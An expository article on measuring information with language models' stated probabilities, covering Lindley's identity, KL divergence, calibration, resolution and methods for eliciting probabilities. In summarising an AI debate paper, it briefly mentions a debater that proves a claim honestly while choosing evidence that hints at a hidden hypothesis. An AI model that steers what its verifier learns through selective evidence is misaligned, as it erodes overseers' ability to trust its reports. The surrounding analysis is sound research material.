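# Language models' stated probabilities as measures of information: calibration, KL divergence and mutual information

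## Priors, posteriors, mutual information and calibration

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another on average, such as how much a blood test reveals about a disease. Computing it requires probabilities, and researchers have begun to get these from language models. A model can state how probable each answer to a question is, read some evidence, and then state the probabilities again. Some researchers measure the difference between the two sets of probabilities with KL divergence, and treat the average as the mutual information between the evidence and the answer.

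The correct probabilities given a piece of text are rarely available. Woodrow and Piech (2026) point out in *PromptNCE* that exact computation is intractable in all but the simplest cases, and that trained estimators need a lot of data from the task at hand. Asking a language model is more practical because it takes only a prompt, but the probabilities the model states may differ from the correct ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident in their answers on average.

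### A signal that is right 70% of the time

Suppose we have a large set of yes/no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Each question comes with a short note that indicates the correct answer 70% of the time, whether that answer is yes or no. The unknown answer is the target, Y, and the note is the signal, X.

Before reading the note, a sensible person gives yes a probability of 0.5, because yes is the answer half the time. A prior is the distribution someone holds before seeing the evidence. The base rate is the actual frequency of each answer, p(y). A prior can differ from the base rate, because people can be mistaken or can start from a uniform distribution when they have nothing better. Whatever distribution a calculation starts from therefore has its own name, the reference prior, π. In this example the base rate is uniform, so π can be both the base rate and the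 uniform distribution.

Now count. Out of 100 questions, 50 have the answer yes, and the note points to yes on 35 of those. It also points to yes, wrongly, on 15 of the 50 questions whose answer is no. So 35 of the 50 notes that point to yes are right, and the probability of yes after reading such a note is 0.7. Bayes' rule gives the same figure:

p(yes | note points to yes) = p(note points to yes | yes) × p(yes) / p(note points to yes) = 0.7 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.7

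After a note that points to no, the probability of yes is 0.3. This probability comes from the exact posterior, p(y|x), which gives the true frequency of each target value among cases with the same signal. A language model's stated posterior, q(y|x), is the distribution it reports after reading the note, and it need not equal p(y|x).

Entropy puts a number on uncertainty. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, which comes to one bit at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 1. Entropy is the average surprise:

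H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For a yes/no target this reduces to the binary entropy h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability of yes. Before the note, the entropy is h(0.5) = 1 bit. After the note it is h(0.7) ≈ 0.881 bits, and since h(0.3) = h(0.7), the direction of the note makes no difference. The average entropy that remains after the signal is the conditional entropy, H(Y|X), so here H(Y|X) is 0.881 as well. Mutual information is what the signal has removed:

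I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − h(0.7) ≈ 0.119 bits

A note that is right half the time gives no information, so one that is right 70% of the time gives only a little. The amount rises slowly with accuracy: 0.029 bits at 60%, 0.531 bits at 90%, and the full bit only at 100%.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the entropy of the signal minus the entropy that remains once the target is known. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) uses this form to help a language model choose its questions in 20 Questions. In the paper's illustrative figures, the reply to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain if the hidden person were known, so the mutual information is 0.80 bits. The reply to a question about thrash metal versus death metal has a similar entropy, 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain even if the person were known, so the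 mutual information is about 0.01 bits.

KL divergence, which takes its name from Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, compares two distributions over the same values. The divergence of r from s is the average log ratio of the two, with r supplying the weights:

D(r‖s) = Σ r(y) log₂ [r(y) / s(y)]

For the posterior (0.7, 0.3) and the base rate (0.5, 0.5), the log ratios are log₂(1.4) ≈ 0.485 and log₂(0.6) ≈ −0.737. Weighting them by 0.7 and 0.3 and adding gives the KL divergence of the posterior from the base rate, 0.340 − 0.221 = 0.119 bits. KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The divergence of the base rate from the posterior is 0.126 bits, so the order matters and KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

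### Lindley's identity

The divergence of the posterior from the base rate came out equal to the mutual information, and this holds for any signal and any target, provided one takes the average over signals. The proof is short. Write out the average divergence, then use p(x) p(y|x) = p(x,y) and split the logarithm:

Σₓ p(x) D(p(·|x)‖p) = Σₓ p(x) Σ_y p(y|x) log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

= Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y|x) − Σ p(x,y) log₂ p(y)

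= −H(Y|X) + H(Y) = I(X;Y)

The sum with log₂ p(y|x) is minus the conditional entropy by definition. In the sum with log₂ p(y), the signal appears only in the weights p(x,y). Adding these over all signals gives p(y), so the sum is minus the entropy H(Y). This also means that exact posteriors average to the base rate. In the example, half the notes lead to 0.7 and half to 0.3, and the mean is the base rate of 0.5. The proof therefore relies on the posterior being exact and the reference prior being the base rate.

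This way of measuring evidence goes back to Dennis Lindley. His *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) applied Shannon's measure for messages sent over noisy channels to experiments, treating the unknown parameter as the message and the data as the received signal. Lindley measured information as the fall in entropy from prior to posterior. In *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010) compare this with the KL version and show that the two have the same average, now known as Lindley's measure. They add that this equality does not generally hold for the broader families of measures that extend Shannon's entropy and KL divergence, such as Rényi's.

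Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world, not to reach a decision, and information can be useless for a decision. In an example from *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026), carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 1 and being without one in the rain has a loss of 3, so carrying the umbrella minimizes expected loss whenever the probability of rain exceeds 0.25. Someone who starts at 0.5 carries it, and still carries it whether the 70% note moves them to 0.7 or to 0.3. The note therefore provides 0.119 bits of information each day without changing the decision.

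### One divergence is not a mutual information

The running example is symmetric, so each single divergence equals the average. This simplifies the arithmetic but is a little misleading. If the base rate of yes is 0.9 and the note is still 70% reliable for both answers, the two notes no longer have the same effect.

| Note points to | Share of cases | Exact posterior of yes | Fall in entropy (bits) | KL divergence from base rate (bits) |
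|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.66 | 0.955 | 0.202 | 0.029 |
| no | 0.34 | 0.794 | −0.265 | 0.071 |
| weighted average | | | 0.044 | 0.044 |

The mutual information is 0.044 bits, the average of the notes' divergences weighted by how often each kind of note occurs. No single note has that divergence. A plain average of 0.029 and 0.071 would give 0.050 bits, and someone who collected only the notes that contradict expectation would report 0.071.

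The table also shows that the fall in entropy and the KL divergence agree only on average. A note that points to "no" makes a nearly settled question doubtful again, so entropy rises. Gureckis's *A Note About Negative Information* quotes Lindley's remark that a "surprising" result may leave an experimenter less sure than before, along with his theorem that an experiment is nonetheless informative "on the average". The KL divergence, by contrast, cannot be negative for any single signal. As Ebrahimi and colleagues explain, it shows that the distribution has changed, but not whether the new one is more or less certain.

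The theorem about the average assumes that signals arrive as often as the prior implies. Gureckis describes a colleague's simulations in which the prior was so wrong that every observation was surprising at first. In such cases, entropy can rise even on average.

Papers use different terms for these quantities, so a figure for one case is easily mistaken for an average over all cases. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, use "information gain" for the fall in entropy after one outcome and "expected information gain" for the average, which is the mutual information. *AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system that uses a language model to find promising scientific hypotheses, uses "Bayesian surprise" for the KL divergence between the model's beliefs before and after it sees one result. Woodrow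 and Piech use a finer measure, pointwise mutual information, which is the log ratio of p(y|x) to p(y) for one signal and one value of the target. Their data include a word-association experiment in which 94% of people who saw the cue "shove" answered "push", a word that makes up 0.05% of answers across all cues. That pair has a log ratio of almost 11 bits, but this doesn't mean that cue words carry 11 bits about the answers on average. Banerjee (2025), in *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth*, makes the general point that mutual information is a property of the whole experiment, "not of one realized posterior".

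### Two kinds of calibration

All of these formulas take exact posteriors as given. A stated posterior may not fit the world, and a single case cannot settle whether it does. If a meteorologist gives rain a probability of 0.7, that day's weather cannot show whether 0.7 was the true figure. But as Gupta and Ramdas (2021) observe in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, one can collect all the days on which the meteorologist said 0.7 and check whether it rained on about 70% of them. Forecasts that match observed frequencies in this way are called calibrated. Dawid gives the classic statement in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982): of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30 percent, 30 percent occur in the long run.

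For a target with several values there is a strong and a weak way to carry this over. Full calibration looks at the entire stated distribution. Treat the stated posterior as a random quantity Q, since it varies with the signal, and require that

P(Y = y | Q = q) = q(y) for every value y and every distribution q that the forecaster states.

Among all the cases in which the forecaster states 50% A, 30% B and 20% C, in other words, A has to turn out true in 50%, B in 30% and C in 20%. Gupta and Ramdas use the term canonical calibration for this. Top-answer calibration looks only at the favoured answer and asks that it be right as often as its stated probability says:

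P(Y = favoured answer | stated probability of the favoured answer = c) = c

In machine learning, top-answer calibration is usually called confidence calibration. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, confirms that full calibration implies it. The converse is false, partly because confidence calibration places no condition on how the forecaster divides the remaining probability among the other answers.

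A calibration check that pools all favoured answers can also pass a forecaster whose stated probability is badly wrong for every one of them. Gupta and Ramdas give the example of a predictor that faces two equally common kinds of patient. It diagnoses disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, always with probability 0.6. The diagnosis of disease 1 is right 20% of the time and the diagnosis of disease 2 is always right, so overall the predictor is right in 60% of cases, exactly as stated. They found a milder version in a real image classifier. When it gave its favoured label a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, its overall accuracy matched the stated average of about 0.545, but its accuracy was about 0.2 for one label and 0.9 for another.

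The weak form, top-answer calibration, is popular because the strong form, full calibration, is hard to check. Gupta and Ramdas note that verifying full calibration becomes infeasible with as few as four or five possible values, because there are too many distinct distributions and too few cases of each. Checking is easier for yes/no targets, where one number fixes the whole distribution. The two forms still differ there, because a test of top-answer calibration puts "yes, 0.7" and "no, 0.7" in one group, where errors in opposite directions can cancel. Full calibration requires each of those answers to be right 70% of the time.

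Exact posteriors are always fully calibrated. By definition, among all the signals that lead to the same posterior distribution, the target's values occur with exactly the frequencies that distribution gives. But a calibrated forecaster need not state exact posteriors, or anything useful. In the running example, someone who ignores every note and always says 0.5 is fully calibrated, because they state only one distribution and the answer is yes in half of all cases.

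Masnadi-Shirazi (2013), in *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers*, adapts an example from the statisticians Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg. In a place where it rains on 50 days out of 100, one weatherman says 50% every day. The other says 100% on the 50 rainy days and 0% on the 50 dry ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster distinguishes rainy days from dry days. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, give an example where it rains every other day. Anyone could learn to predict this pattern, yet a constant forecast of 50% is still calibrated in the long run.

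These forecasters differ in refinement, or sharpness, which is how far their stated probabilities move towards 0 and 1. For a base rate of 0.5, the average divergence of the stated probabilities from the base rate is 0 bits for the forecaster who always says 0.5, 0.119 bits for one who reads the 70% note correctly, and 1 bit for the weatherman who is always right. Höltgen observes that calibration is harder to achieve with more informative predictions, and that a forecaster can avoid this difficulty by always stating the base rate. A language model can do the same. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of the confidence that models state before and after reasoning, warns that a model which gives its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can look well calibrated on the standard error measure, even though its confidence doesn't show which answers are likely to be wrong.

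## The argument that average divergence from the prior measures information

Lindley's identity holds for exact posteriors, but a language model supplies stated ones. The calculation goes through either way. Take the stated posterior for each signal, compute its KL divergence from the reference prior, and average over the signals, weighting each by how often it occurs:

claimed information = Σₓ p(x) D(q(·|x)‖π)

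The information is called "claimed" because the formula doesn't use outcomes. If a model states 0.7 or 0.3 after each note in the running example, its claimed information is 0.119 bits, whether the notes turn out to be right 70% of the time, half the time or never. Researchers can therefore compute the measure without collecting outcomes, even for questions that nobody can answer yet. But they have only an argument, and no data, to connect the figure to the amount of information in the signal.

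Woodrow and Piech rely on a similar argument for single pairs of texts. They put a model's stated probabilities straight into the formula for pointwise mutual information, and they believe they are the first to do so by prompting. They attribute possible errors to the model's knowledge of the relevant distributions "rather than its calibration". This disagrees with the account below partly because they use "calibration" to refer to a model's confidence in a final answer. If the target is the word people say after hearing "shove", a model that knows the distribution states probabilities that match the frequencies of people's answers, so it is calibrated. Their test is also lenient, because it scores estimates by how well they rank the pairs. The best rank correlation is 0.78. A model that doubled every log ratio would rank the pairs perfectly, but its estimates would be twice the correct amount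 of information, so reading an estimate as a number of bits requires more than a good ranking.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The report is a probability distribution over the target.
2. The reference prior is the base rate, so π(y) = p(y).
3. The reports are fully calibrated.
4. The report keeps everything in the signal that bears on the target.

The conclusion is that claimed information equals I(X;Y), the mutual information between signal and target.

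The argument requires a probability distribution, so the probabilities must add up to one and cover every value the target can take. A prompt can easily break this requirement. Woodrow and Piech discuss prompts that ask a model to divide all of its probability among a few listed answers, even when people often give other answers. If the listed answers have a total true probability of only 0.5, an answer with a true probability of 0.2 ends up with 0.4. They fix this by adding an "other" option, which gave the best conditional probabilities on all three of their datasets.

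The base-rate premise is not independent of calibration. If the reports are fully calibrated, their average is the overall frequency of each value:

Σ_q P(Q = q) q(y) = Σ_q P(Q = q) P(Y = y | Q = q) = p(y)

So anyone who knows that the reports are calibrated can average them to get the base rate. If the reports are not calibrated, their average can be quite different from the base rate.

### What calibration gives without the fourth premise

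Suppose that the reports are distributions, that the reference prior is the base rate and that calibration holds, but leave open whether the model has used everything in the signal. Signals that lead to the same report contribute the same divergence, so the average over signals can become an average over reports:

claimed information = Σ_q P(Q = q) Σ_y q(y) log₂ [q(y) / p(y)]

By calibration, q(y) = P(Y = y | Q = q). Substituting this in both places gives

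Σ_q P(Q = q) Σ_y P(Y = y | Q = q) log₂ [P(Y = y | Q = q) / p(y)] = I(Q;Y)

The last step applies Lindley's identity again, with the report in place of the signal. This works because a calibrated report is the exact posterior for someone who sees only the report, not the signal.

The substitution outside the logarithm is the important one. There, q(y) is a weight, the model's estimate of how often y will turn out true. Measuring that frequency normally requires outcomes, but if the model is calibrated, its estimate can be used instead. Calibration must hold for every value of the target, not only the model's top answer, because the sum includes them all.

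Forecasting research calls this quantity resolution. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) defines a forecast's resolution as the average divergence between the base rate and the forecast after correction for any miscalibration. With logarithmic scoring, the divergence is KL divergence and resolution is I(Q;Y). A calibrated forecast needs no correction, so its claimed information equals its resolution. Pohle also proves that a forecast containing more information never has lower resolution.

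I(Q;Y) is the information in the report, and the question was about the information in the signal. The data processing inequality connects them. It states that no processing of a signal can increase the information it carries about something else. The reason is visible in a decomposition:

I(X;Y) = I(Q;Y) + I(X;Y|Q)

The last term, a conditional mutual information, is how much someone who already had the report could still learn about the target by reading the signal. It can't be negative, so I(Q;Y) is at most I(X;Y). The bound also holds for models whose answers to the same prompt vary because of random sampling, since the randomness may make the report less informative but adds no information about the target.

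So calibration makes claimed information a lower bound on the information in the signal. The two are equal only if the leftover term is zero, which is the fourth premise. If the signal adds nothing to the report, the exact posterior given the signal is the same as the exact posterior given the report, which by calibration is the report itself. Calibration and the fourth premise together therefore amount to the claim that the stated posteriors are exact, which Lindley's identity already required.

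Still, the split is useful because researchers can test calibration against outcomes, at least for targets with few values, but can't confirm from reports and outcomes that the model has used the whole signal. They can sometimes show that it hasn't. If a second calibrated model reads the same signals and has higher claimed information, the first model must have missed something, though the second may have missed something too.

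The decomposition also requires the report to depend on the target only through the signal. Language models break this condition whenever they can give the answer without the signal. Suppose half the questions in a set have the answer yes, and the note accompanying each question is a coin toss. A model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99 every time and is right 99% of the time. Its reports are calibrated, and their claimed information is 1 − h(0.99) ≈ 0.919 bits, but the notes contain none of that information. The lower bound still holds for the question, the note and the model's memory taken together, but not for the note alone, whose information the researcher usually wants to measure.

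### A calibrated model that misses half of the signal

The gap between the report and the signal can be large. Suppose half the notes come from an expert who is right 90% of the time, half come from someone who guesses, and each note is signed. As before, the answer is yes to half the questions. A reader who checks the signature assigns probability 0.9 to the answer in an expert's note and 0.5 to the answer in a guesser's. The expert's notes provide 1 − h(0.9) ≈ 0.531 bits each and the guesser's provide none, so the signal carries about 0.266 bits on average.

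A model could ignore the signature and always give 0.7 to the answer the note points to. Of 100 notes, 50 come from the expert, of which 45 are right, and 50 come from the guesser, of which 25 are right. The total is 70 right out of 100, which matches the stated probability. Since yes and no are symmetric in the example, the model is fully calibrated. Its claimed information is 1 − h(0.7) ≈ 0.119 bits.

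| Reader | Probability given to the expert's answer | Probability given to the guesser's answer | Claimed information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the signature | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.266 |
| Ignores the signature | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.119 |
| Ignores the note | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

All three readers would pass a calibration test on the same notes and questions. The model that ignores the signature loses 0.147 bits, more than half of the information the notes carry about the answer. This loss is the term I(X;Y|Q), which is how much someone who had only the model's stated probability of 0.7 could still learn about the answer by looking at the notes.

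This example works only if the signature is part of the signal. If the notes were unsigned, readers couldn't tell the expert's from the guesser's, so they would have to treat each note as 70% reliable, and 0.7 would be the exact posterior. The signal would then carry 0.119 bits, and the model would have extracted all of it. Whether a report is complete therefore depends on exactly what the model was reading.

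A forecaster can also lose information by reading a signal imprecisely. In an example from Pohle, the target is the sum of two independent random quantities, each with a standard normal distribution. A forecaster who sees the first quantity exactly has a resolution of 0.5 bits. A second forecaster sees it with added noise that has half the quantity's variance, knows how much noise to expect, and widens the forecast accordingly. Both are calibrated, but the second forecaster's resolution is only about 0.29 bits.

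Pohle lists three possible reasons for low resolution: the forecaster used the available information badly, the forecaster had too little information, or the target is unpredictable. These reasons are hard to tell apart in practice, including for a language model. If a calibrated model's probabilities diverge far from the prior on average after it reads a text, and it had not learned the answers beforehand, the text must contain at least that much information. A small average divergence is harder to interpret, because the text may be uninformative or the model may have used it badly.

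### An imagined world in which the reports are true

Without calibration the lower bound is gone, but the calculation doesn't become meaningless. It gives an exact answer to a different question. Imagine a world with the same signals, arriving as often as they really do, in which the model's reports are true by decree. Whenever the model reads signal x, chance picks the value of the target according to the stated posterior q(y|x). The joint distribution in this world is

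r(x,y) = p(x) q(y|x)

and its base rate is the average report:

q̄(y) = Σₓ p(x) q(y|x)

In that world the stated posteriors are exact, so Lindley's identity applies:

Σₓ p(x) D(q(·|x)‖q̄) = mutual information of signal and target under r

This argument holds however inaccurate the model's reports are. It requires only that the reports be probability distributions and that the reference prior be their average. Using any other prior increases the average divergence by the divergence of the average report from that prior.

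Suppose a model reads people's horoscopes and predicts whether they will get a promotion. It states a probability of 0.9 after a cheerful horoscope and 0.1 after a gloomy one, and the two kinds are equally common. The average probability is 0.5, and the claimed information is 0.531 bits. That would be the correct mutual information if horoscopes were right 90% of the time, but they presumably predict nothing, so the actual mutual information is zero.

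A language model's predictions of the next token, a word or piece of a word, allow the same calculation on a larger scale. Shim (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave three models 1,000 overlapping passages from each of several books and recorded the full distribution for the token after each passage. Shim then computed the entropy of the averaged distribution and the average entropy of the individual distributions, and used their ratio as an index of uncertainty. Their difference is the mutual information between passage and next token in the imagined world where each next token is drawn from the model's own prediction.

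For passages of 600 tokens from *Ulysses*, the difference is 7.9 bits for Llama 3.3, which has about 70 billion parameters, 5.8 bits for a small DeepSeek model and 5.6 bits for a small Qwen model. The models divide text into tokens somewhat differently, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But how much a passage reveals about its continuation shouldn't depend on the model, and the figures differ by more than two bits. The larger model may be better at extracting the information in the passage, or it may just be more certain. We can't tell which from the two entropies, because neither depends on the word that Joyce actually wrote.

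In Shim's figures for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Llama's remaining uncertainty about the next token averages 0.116 bits after 600 tokens. Shim regards this as strong evidence that the model memorised the book in training. If so, its predictions may be mostly correct, but the passage has served mainly to identify a place in the memorised text.

Claimed information can equal the true mutual information when every report is wrong. One of Pohle's forecasters knows exactly what the signal shows but always reverses its sign. In the running example, this would be a model that gives 0.3 to the answer each 70% note points to. The average report is 0.5, the base rate, and the claimed information is 0.119 bits, the same amount the notes carry. Someone who took the reports at face value would do worse than by ignoring the notes, although anyone who knew about the mistake could reverse the reports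 and recover all the information.

### Posteriors computed from a known model

In some settings the premises hold by construction, and it's easy to carry the identity over to language models without noticing that the premises aren't guaranteed there. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a clear example of such a setting. In AI debate, competing AI systems argue in front of a weaker verifier that must judge a claim it couldn't check alone. The paper examines how much the debate can reveal about a hidden hypothesis that isn't part of the claim. For example, the claim may be that a bridge is unsafe, and the hidden hypothesis may be that neglected maintenance caused the damage. A debater can prove the claim honestly and still choose evidence that hints at the hypothesis.

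The paper gives a toy example in which a program has to find any one of the marked entries in a list and picks entries at random until it hits one. Three quarters of the marked entries are in the first half of the list under one hypothesis and in the second half under the other. The program always returns a correct answer, and its running time has the same distribution under both hypotheses, but the half in which it finds an entry is evidence about which hypothesis is true. If the hypotheses are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the favoured one a probability of 0.75 afterwards. The KL divergence from the prior is 1 − h(0.75) ≈ 0.189 bits whichever half the entry is in, so the average divergence, which is the mutual information, is also 0.189 bits.

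The main proof applies the same step to a whole debate. After each round, Bayes' rule yields a new probability for the hidden hypothesis, and the expected KL divergence from the previous one equals the mutual information between the hypothesis and the new piece of transcript. These probabilities are exact posteriors, not a language model's stated estimates, because the protocol and the debater's strategy fix the probability of every message. Holland and colleagues also explicitly assume that the observed history includes all the information used in updating, which is not true of the model that already knew the answers.

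Because the posteriors in the proof are exact, the expected divergences over all rounds add up to at most the initial entropy of the hypothesis. The divergences of a model's stated posteriors can exceed this limit. For example, if the base rate of yes is 0.9, the entropy of the target is 0.469 bits, but a model that always answers "no" with complete certainty has a claimed information of log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 3.32 bits.

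The paper's definition of disclosure concerns the information available to the verifier, whether or not the verifier notices it or interprets it correctly. A footnote suggests a separate measure for studying distorted beliefs. Replacing the computed posteriors with probabilities stated by a language model judge would therefore measure how the judge reacts to the transcript rather than what the transcript reveals.

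A known model can still be false, though. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (Bonilla, Zhao and Steinberg, 2026) describes a method for choosing which questions to ask an expert about cause and effect. The method keeps a weighted collection of candidate causal graphs and a formula for how likely the expert is to answer "A causes B", "B causes A" or "no direct link" if a given graph is correct. From these it computes the mutual information between the graph and the expert's next answer, and picks the question with the highest value. Apart from the error of using a finite collection of graphs, this is the correct mutual information if experts behave as the formula assumes. Whether they do is an empirical question. Bonilla and colleagues tested several departures from the assumed behaviour and found that the method remained competitive.

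*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes experiments that test language models in such a setting. They fix the prior from outside, on the grounds that a rational posterior is well defined only relative to a prior, and then compare the model's beliefs with those of an exact Bayesian agent as evidence accumulates. The comparison requires a known probability for each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. No such probabilities exist for a newspaper article or a doctor's letter, and these are the cases where people most want to ask a language model instead.

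### Measuring the model's beliefs instead

One can defend the measure without calibration by treating it as a description of how far the evidence moves the model's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate. This is a respectable position with a long Bayesian tradition. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives a version for an agent that has its own model of how hidden states produce observations. The agent rates a plan partly by the mutual information between the hidden state and the coming observation, which the paper describes as "the information the agent expects the observation to bring". Every probability in the calculation is the agent's own, so none of them has to match a frequency in the world.

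But the subjective measure also has conditions, which claimed information doesn't automatically meet. The subjective measure averages over possible observations, weighted by the agent's own probabilities for them, while claimed information averages over the signals that actually arrive. If the model gives good news a high probability but the researcher's sample contains mostly bad news, the average is no longer the expectation under the model's own probabilities, even if each update is sensible.

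The prior also has to be the model's current belief. *AutoDiscovery*, a system that searches for hypotheses whose test results surprise a language model, originally took the model's prior for each hypothesis without reference to earlier findings. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) points out that a hypothesis that follows from earlier discoveries can then still produce a large shift in belief and count as surprising. When human experts judged hypotheses in sequence, they revised their initial beliefs in light of past discoveries in roughly half of the cases. So a subjective measure that compares the posterior with an outdated prior misdescribes even the model's own beliefs.

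Where these conditions hold, a researcher can use the subjective reading to learn which evidence a model reacts to and how strongly, and to guide a search. *AutoDiscovery* uses it to guide a search, with the explicit simplification that the aim is to extend the model's own knowledge. In a study with more than 500 hypotheses, 67% of the findings that surprised the model also surprised experts in the field. This is decent evidence that the model's surprise can stand in for an expert's, but it compares one set of beliefs with another, so it doesn't show that either measures how much a result reveals about the truth.

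A theorem by Duersch and Catanach (2019), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, helps to locate what is missing. They start from a few requirements, among them that information should be an average, that it should add up over independent questions and that it should be zero if beliefs don't change. They prove that the information in a move from belief q₀ to belief q₁ must then have the form

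Σ r(y) log [q₁(y) / q₀(y)]

up to the choice of units. The formula contains three distributions. The third, r, supplies the weights and represents the best available understanding of what is true. KL divergence is the special case in which r is the new belief q₁ itself, so that the belief grades its own change.

Duersch and Catanach give the example of a program that reads handwritten digits. It starts with a probability of 0.1 for each digit, and after seeing one image it gives 0.952 to zero. They first labelled the image a three, which was wrong, and then corrected the label to zero. The KL divergence from the starting probabilities was 3.02 bits both times, because its calculation doesn't use the label. When they used the label to set the weights in the average, the result was −7.11 bits with the wrong label and 3.25 bits with the right one.

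They also describe how two schools of Bayesian thought would interpret this measurement. A subjectivist may calculate information from any point of view, including the model's own, while an objectivist would consider the measurement only as well justified as the distribution that supplies the weights. The theorem is compatible with both views. But even for a subjectivist, the result describes only the model, for example that this image shifted its probabilities by 3.02 bits.

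It doesn't follow that the image contains 3.02 bits about the digit. A model with a higher figure hasn't necessarily understood more, because it may only be more confident. Nor does a higher figure for one text than another show that the first is more informative, unless the model errs in the same way on both. A researcher who adopts the subjective reading but then writes that a text contains a certain number of bits about its topic has returned to the original argument, which requires calibration. On the subjective reading, horoscopes do give the model in the earlier example 0.531 bits, which is useful for studying how much uninformative text changes the model's probabilities.

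## Obtaining the posterior and the prior from a language model

Computing claimed information requires two distributions over the target: a stated posterior for each signal and a reference prior. A language model provides neither directly. It produces text one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Researchers get a distribution over answers by asking the model to write down percentages, reading off the probabilities of the tokens that stand for the answers, or having the model answer the same question many times and counting how often it gives each answer.

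The methods can disagree about the same question. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) illustrates two of them with a survey question about how important family is in life. The token probabilities are 0.21 for "very important", 0.65 for "rather important", 0.10 for "not very important" and 0.04 for "not at all important". The written percentages, in the same order, are 40, 35, 15 and 10. The two methods favour different answers, and the KL divergence from a uniform distribution is 0.605 bits for the token probabilities and 0.198 bits for the percentages. These numbers are only illustrative, but a threefold difference like this would carry over directly to the amount of information claimed.

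### Asking for numbers

Asking for percentages requires only text access, so it works with any model. In an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the prompt contains the question "How much do you trust vaccines?" and four answers from "a lot" to "not at all", and the model replies with 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05. The reply is a distribution over the target itself, as the formula requires. But the model generates these numbers like any other text, so nothing forces them to add up to one or to match how often the model would give each answer.

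If the probabilities in a reply don't add up to 1, they need to be corrected. *Speak vs. Know* handles the rare replies that don't form a distribution by asking again at increasing temperatures until the model gives a valid one. (Temperature controls how randomly the model picks its tokens. At 0 it always picks the most probable one.) Another option is to rescale the probabilities by dividing each one by the total. This overstates the listed answers if the missing probability belongs to answers that aren't on the list, which is why Woodrow and Piech add an "other" option.

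Models also round the probabilities they state. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100% and is mostly a multiple of five. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) traces this rounding to the token probabilities at the point where a model writes its confidence. Among the five most probable tokens there, multiples of five held 92.4% of the probability in Llama 4 Maverick and 94.1% in Qwen3-235B.

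Rounding a stated probability distorts the measured information only slightly in the middle of the scale, but more near 0% and 100%. With a prior of 50%, rounding 72% to 70% lowers the KL divergence from 0.145 to 0.119 bits, while rounding 97% to 100% raises it from 0.806 bits to 1 bit.

If the model gives an answer 0% before it reads the text and 1% afterwards, the KL divergence is infinite. Researchers can replace zeros with a small floor value, but that value then partly determines the result. For example, if a model moves from 0% to 50% on a yes/no question, the divergence is 3.98 bits with a floor of 0.1% and 2.33 bits with a floor of 1%.

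The format of the request also affects calibration, though no one can yet predict how. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports earlier work on GPT-4 in which asking for four candidate answers with probabilities, instead of one answer, lowered calibration error on two sets of questions and raised it on a third.

### Reading token probabilities

A researcher can use the model's next-token probabilities instead of the percentages it writes. If the answers are labelled A to D, one pass through the model gives a probability for each letter. This distribution is over the next token after a particular prompt, and only indirectly over the target.

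The method requires access to those probabilities, but most commercial services that provide them do so only for the most probable tokens, often the top 20. An answer missing from the list has an unknown probability, and studies handle this differently. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) asks the model for a rating from 0 to 5 and gives any missing digit the smallest probability on the returned list, which makes the model look slightly less certain than it is. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes a case from every analysis that needs a complete distribution if the probabilities of the valid answers on the list add up to less than 0.90.

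The total probability on the listed answers can be low even when the list is complete, because the model may start its reply with words such as "Based on" or "It". Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.06, "no" has 0.02, and other openings like these have the remaining 0.92. Rescaling gives 0.75 and 0.25, so the researcher reports that the model is fairly confident, based on only 8% of the probability. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (Dixon, 2026) gives a bound on the error after rescaling. Let e be the total error in the probabilities before rescaling, and m a lower limit on the share of probability that truly belongs to the listed answers. If e is smaller than m, the absolute errors in the rescaled distribution add up to at most 2e/m. With e = 0.03, the bound is 0.075 when m is 0.8 and 0.30 when m is 0.2.

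Answers longer than one token take more work. Some models write "23" as "2" followed by "3", so the probability of 23 is the probability of "2" times the probability of "3" given "2". The researcher also has to avoid counting the probability of "20" toward "2". This takes a lot of computation when the target has hundreds of values. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that a distribution over 300 airports, each with a three-letter code, would take 300 to 900 passes through the model.

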